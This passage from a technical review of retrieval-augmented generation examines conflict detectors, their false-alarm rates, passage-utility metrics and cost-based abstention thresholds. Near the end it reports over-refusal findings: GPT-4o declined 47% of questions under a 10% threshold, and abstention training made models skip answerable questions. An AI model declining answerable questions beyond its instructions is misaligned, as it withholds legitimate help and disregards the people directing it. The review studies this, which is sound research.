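The error rate after an alarm would therefore be 21.9% for a true alarm and 32.8% for a false one. A developer who measured β only on altered passages would calculate a break-even precision of 31%. With separate rates for true and false alarms, each true alarm lowers the error rate by 15.1 points and each false alarm raises it by 17.7, so the break-even precision is 17.7 / (15.1 + 17.7) = 54%.

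CDD oddly did better on altered passages than on sound ones. Chen, Qian and colleagues suggest that many alterations left other evidence for the right answer in place, and that their string matching may have credited hedged answers. The alterations may also have been easier for Gemini to handle because Gemini wrote them. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the 17.7-point loss on sound passages is too large to ignore.

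They also tried using CDD only when a contradiction score from Gemini exceeded 0.7. This sent 30% of the altered cases to CDD and gave 68.5% accuracy. Sending a random 30% would have given about 67.5% accuracy, so the score was hardly better than chance at choosing the cases that CDD could fix.

The faults a detector misses may also differ from those it catches. The upload judge of Zahweh and colleagues tended to miss pairs that differ only in one name or number, and they cite earlier evidence that slightly altered numbers mislead generators more reliably than implausible numbers do. If this pattern holds, a missed fault does more damage than an average one, and the calculation above overstates the saving.

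### How rare faults lower precision

About 42% of the pairs conflicted in the test of ConflictRAG's detector by Wang and colleagues. Out of every 100 pairs, the detector caught about 36 of the 42 conflicts. Its precision was 92.1%, so it also raised about three false alarms among the other 58 pairs, a rate of about 5.4%.

If only 5% of pairs conflicted, then among 1,000 pairs the detector would catch 43 of the 50 conflicts and wrongly flag 51 of the other 950. Its precision would fall from 92% to about 46%, below the 54% that CDD would need.

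It is plausible that 5% of passage pairs from a web search conflict. About a quarter of the unambiguous questions in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* had conflicting search results. If one of ten results disagrees with the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs conflict, or 20%, and a quarter of that is 5%. The rate depends on the type of question. Almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, compared with only about 20% of those beginning with "who". The dataset counts any two different answers as a conflict, which is a looser standard than logical contradiction.

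*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict some other statement there. This is a rate per fact, not per pair of facts, because a fact counts if it contradicts any one of millions of others.

False alarms also accumulate over a question's pairs. Five passages make ten pairs, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a question with no conflict would be 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or about 43%. The errors are probably not independent, because one confusing passage can cause false alarms in several of its four comparisons, which would concentrate them in fewer questions.

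The figure measured in the PDF test of Zahweh and colleagues is lower. The question-time judge made 9.7 comparisons per question and attached a warning to 11 of the 76 questions that had no conflicting pair (14.5%). With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 8% to 24%. The judge warned about 108 of the 134 questions whose top five chunks held both versions of the relevant fact. At these rates, if a quarter of 1,000 questions had a conflict, readers would see about 200 correct warnings and 110 false ones. If only 5% did, they would see about 40 correct warnings and 140 false ones.

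Ordinary search results contain many passages that could trigger false alarms. For the question "Where do peaches come from?", Cattan and colleagues found pages that only appear to conflict, with some naming China as the fruit's origin and others recommending a farm in California.

### What happened to the answers

Wang and colleagues removed one part of ConflictRAG at a time and measured the share of correct answers on NQ-Conflict, the benchmark they built by planting conflicts.

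| Version of ConflictRAG | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.4% |
| Without notes about conflicts in the answer | 70.1% |
| Without sorting conflicts into types | 63.5% |
| Without resolving conflicts | 58.2% |
| Without detection | 54.8% |

Removing detection lowers performance by 16.6 points, but it also disables every step that depends on detection. The version that detects conflicts without resolving them is only 3.4 points better than the version without detection, so most of the gain comes from acting on detected conflicts.

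For factual conflicts, that action is choosing a source. A language model scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and the system gives more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most. The system chose the source that people considered right in 82.7% of 200 cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 53.4% when the choice was random. Even with a perfect detector, it would therefore choose the wrong source in about one factual conflict in six.

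Detector errors also caused few of ConflictRAG's wrong answers on AmbigQA. The system answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, only 1.9% less often than it would have with a perfect detector.

In the same tests, Self-RAG, which marks passages as relevant or irrelevant, did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on all three benchmarks. On ConflictQA, for example, it scored 47.8% against 49.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it removes too much contradictory evidence, but the gaps are 1.3 to 1.6 points, below their 2-point threshold for a significant difference.

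These benchmarks provide little evidence about how false alarms affect answers. ConflictRAG found conflicts in every ConflictQA question, 75% of NQ-Conflict questions and about 68% of AmbigQA questions. It correctly answered 76.6% of the NQ-Conflict questions that had no conflict, but the paper gives no figure for ordinary RAG on those questions. Some of ConflictRAG's lead also comes from how it presents its answers, since removing the notes about conflicts lowered the language-model judge's scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

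*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tests more directly how a detector's accuracy affects answers. Its system, ProbeRAG, uses a probe to find passage statements that contradict the generator's memory, then marks them and trains the generator to pay more attention to them. The researchers changed only the probe and measured answers on FaithEval, a question set with altered passages.

| Probe | Probe's accuracy | Answer F1 |
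|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3 |
| Weak | 56.4% | 65.7 |
| Standard | 86.7% | 74.4 |
| Strong | 87.4% | 76.3 |

Better detection made answers more faithful to the passages, including false ones, and random marks made them slightly less faithful. The trained generator would presumably follow the false Shanghai passage more readily than before, so the table doesn't show that better detection makes answers true more often.

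### The November 2026 revision test

Zahweh and colleagues tested whether their upload check improves answers when a collection contains contradictory versions of the same documents. They asked 500 questions, 200 of them about a passage whose answer they had replaced in one version. They compared three collections. The clean one held only the original documents, the unchecked one admitted every file, and the checked one used the upload check with a simulated user who always resolved real conflicts correctly. The table covers the 200 affected questions, using the top five chunks by embedding similarity.

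| Collection | Altered chunk reached the generator | Right answers | Answers with the altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Unchecked | 85.0% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Checked | 18.0% | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The check removed most of the contamination, but the 2.5-point gain in right answers amounts to five questions and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). When a cross-encoder chose the chunks, accuracy was 62.5% on the clean collection, 51.0% on the unchecked one and 56.5% on the checked one. The 5.5-point gain from the check was just short of significance (p = 0.051).

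The error formula explains why such a large cut in contamination had so little effect. The altered chunk reached 85% of the affected questions but lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, so contamination made a correct answer about 6.5 points less likely, and a detector had few errors to prevent. The generator seldom repeated the altered value and more often declined to answer. With the cross-encoder, abstentions rose from 32.0% on the clean collection to 42.5% on the unchecked one.

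Real conflicts could cause more wrong answers than the artificial ones, because some of the substituted names were implausible enough for the generator to reject. On the other hand, real users will make mistakes that the simulated user did not. The share of answers containing the altered value fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.03) but a difference of only six questions.

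### Scoring the passages by their effect on the generator

Standard search metrics reward a system for ranking relevant passages highly, but they treat all irrelevant passages alike. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, replace relevance with a passage's utility to a particular generator:

u(q, p) = R(q, p) × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p))

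Here *R* is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The second factor is the probability that the generator will answer from that passage alone, which for an irrelevant passage is the distracting effect of Amiraz and colleagues. Their metric for a set of *k* passages, called UDCG, is

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (1/(3k)) Σ u⁻ )

where u⁺ are the positive utilities, u⁻ the negative ones, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weight of one third on the negative utilities worked well across their generators and datasets.

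Suppose the five tallest-building passages have utilities of 0.95 (encyclopedia), −0.05 (glossary), −0.5 (Merdeka), −0.95 (Shanghai) and −0.9 (Taipei). Removing either the glossary or the Shanghai passage leaves one relevant passage out of four, so precision is 25% in either case. UDCG is higher when the filter removes the more harmful passage: 0.529 without Shanghai, compared with 0.510 without the glossary. The difference looks small because averaging keeps scores between 0.42 and 0.73, so UDCG is more useful for comparing systems than for judging one system on its own.

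Across six generators and five datasets, UDCG's rank correlation with final answer quality was up to 36% higher than that of nDCG, a common search metric. A version that also learned a weight for each position in the prompt did about as well.

Trappolini and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter that picked the best five of 25 passages. When they ranked passages by utility instead of relevance, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 10.6% to 4.9%, while its right answers rose only from 73.5% to 75.1%. Most of the benefit came from the model abstaining where it had previously answered wrongly, which a test that counts only right answers would miss.

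The metric requires known answers, so it can be used to test a detector but not as the detector itself. It also requires the generator's output probabilities. Because it scores each passage alone, it would count a passage that supplies one of two required facts as irrelevant, even if that passage is useful together with one that supplies the other fact.

### Retrieval robustness

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, test the generator with ordinary search results and no planted noise. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be 1 if the generator answers question *q* correctly from *k* documents in order *o*, and 0 otherwise. They define three measures:

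- **No-degradation rate**: the share of cases with *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0), meaning that retrieval did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- **Retrieval size robustness**: the share of cases in which the answer from *k* documents is at least as good as the answer from every smaller number tested.
- **Retrieval order robustness**: the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of *f* across different orders of the same documents.

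If three orders give right, right and wrong, σ is 0.47 and order robustness is 0.06. If all three are wrong, order robustness is 1, so it is useful only alongside accuracy. The no-degradation rate has a similar weakness, because a question the model can't answer from memory always counts as a success. This partly explains why larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones.

All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The remaining failures still lowered accuracy. Retrieval turned about 14% of Mistral Large's answers from right to wrong, and preventing this would have raised its accuracy by about 12 points.

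Prompting the models to pick out the relevant documents before answering did not make them more robust. Cao and colleagues think that real search results are harder to sort than the artificial noise in earlier studies, where similar prompts had helped. Giving each model its own answer from memory as a draft improved robustness, but it seemed to limit how much the models gained from retrieval.

A developer could compare the no-degradation rate with and without a detector to see whether the detector protects answers the generator already knew. But abstentions count as wrong answers, so replacing errors with abstentions would not improve the rate.

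### Setting the threshold from the costs

For a detector that outputs the probability of a fault, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives a standard rule. The system should raise an alarm when that probability is above

T = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the error formula supplies both costs. A false alarm costs β − ε and a miss costs ζ − β, so the first example gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. This equals the break-even precision, but it is a stricter requirement, because each alarm has to be worth raising. A detector whose average precision is well above 25% may still include many alarms that do more harm than good.

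When the system abstains after an alarm, the losses depend on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*W*. With the error rates of 0.2 for sound passages and 0.6 for faulty ones, the threshold changes quickly with *W*.

| *W* | Value of answering, sound passages | Value of answering, faulty passages | Abstain if the probability of a fault is above |
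|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 0% |

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should usually answer despite a likely fault, because it is still right 40% of the time with faulty passages. Models also often answer correctly from insufficient passages, which is another reason not to abstain on all of them. At *W* = 4, answering isn't worthwhile even when the passages are certainly sound, so the developer needs a better generator more than a better detector.

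*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states the equivalent rule for the answer itself. With a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and an abstention scores 0, so the system should answer when its chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The rule dates back to Chow's 1970 work and requires a probability that matches how often the answers are right.

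Many detectors don't provide such a probability. The judge in the study by Zahweh and colleagues, for example, had uniformly high confidence. Even a detector whose probabilities are accurate on the test set will overstate the risk where faults are rarer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct for this in medical diagnosis. The correction multiplies the detector's estimated odds of a fault by the overall odds of a fault in actual use, then divides by the overall odds in the test set.

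For example, a detector tested on pairs of which 42% conflict might give a new pair a 0.70 probability of conflict, or odds of 2.33. If only 5% of pairs conflict in use, the corrected odds are 2.33 × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.42 / 0.58) = 0.17, or a probability of about 15%. The correction assumes that conflicts in the test set look like those in use, which is doubtful when the test conflicts were planted.

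With labelled questions from the system's own documents, a developer can instead try several thresholds and compare their total scores. Data from *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) illustrate this for Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, the system gave 2.5 fewer right answers and 7.2 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −3 and an unanswered question 0, the total per 100 questions rises from −7 to +12.

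Ordinary code outside the generator should apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when its instructions set a threshold of 10%. Training a model to abstain doesn't remove the trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers from passages or from memory, found that such training made models better at declining unanswerable questions but less likely to attempt answerable ones. One 7-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5% after it was trained to answer only from the retrieved documents.
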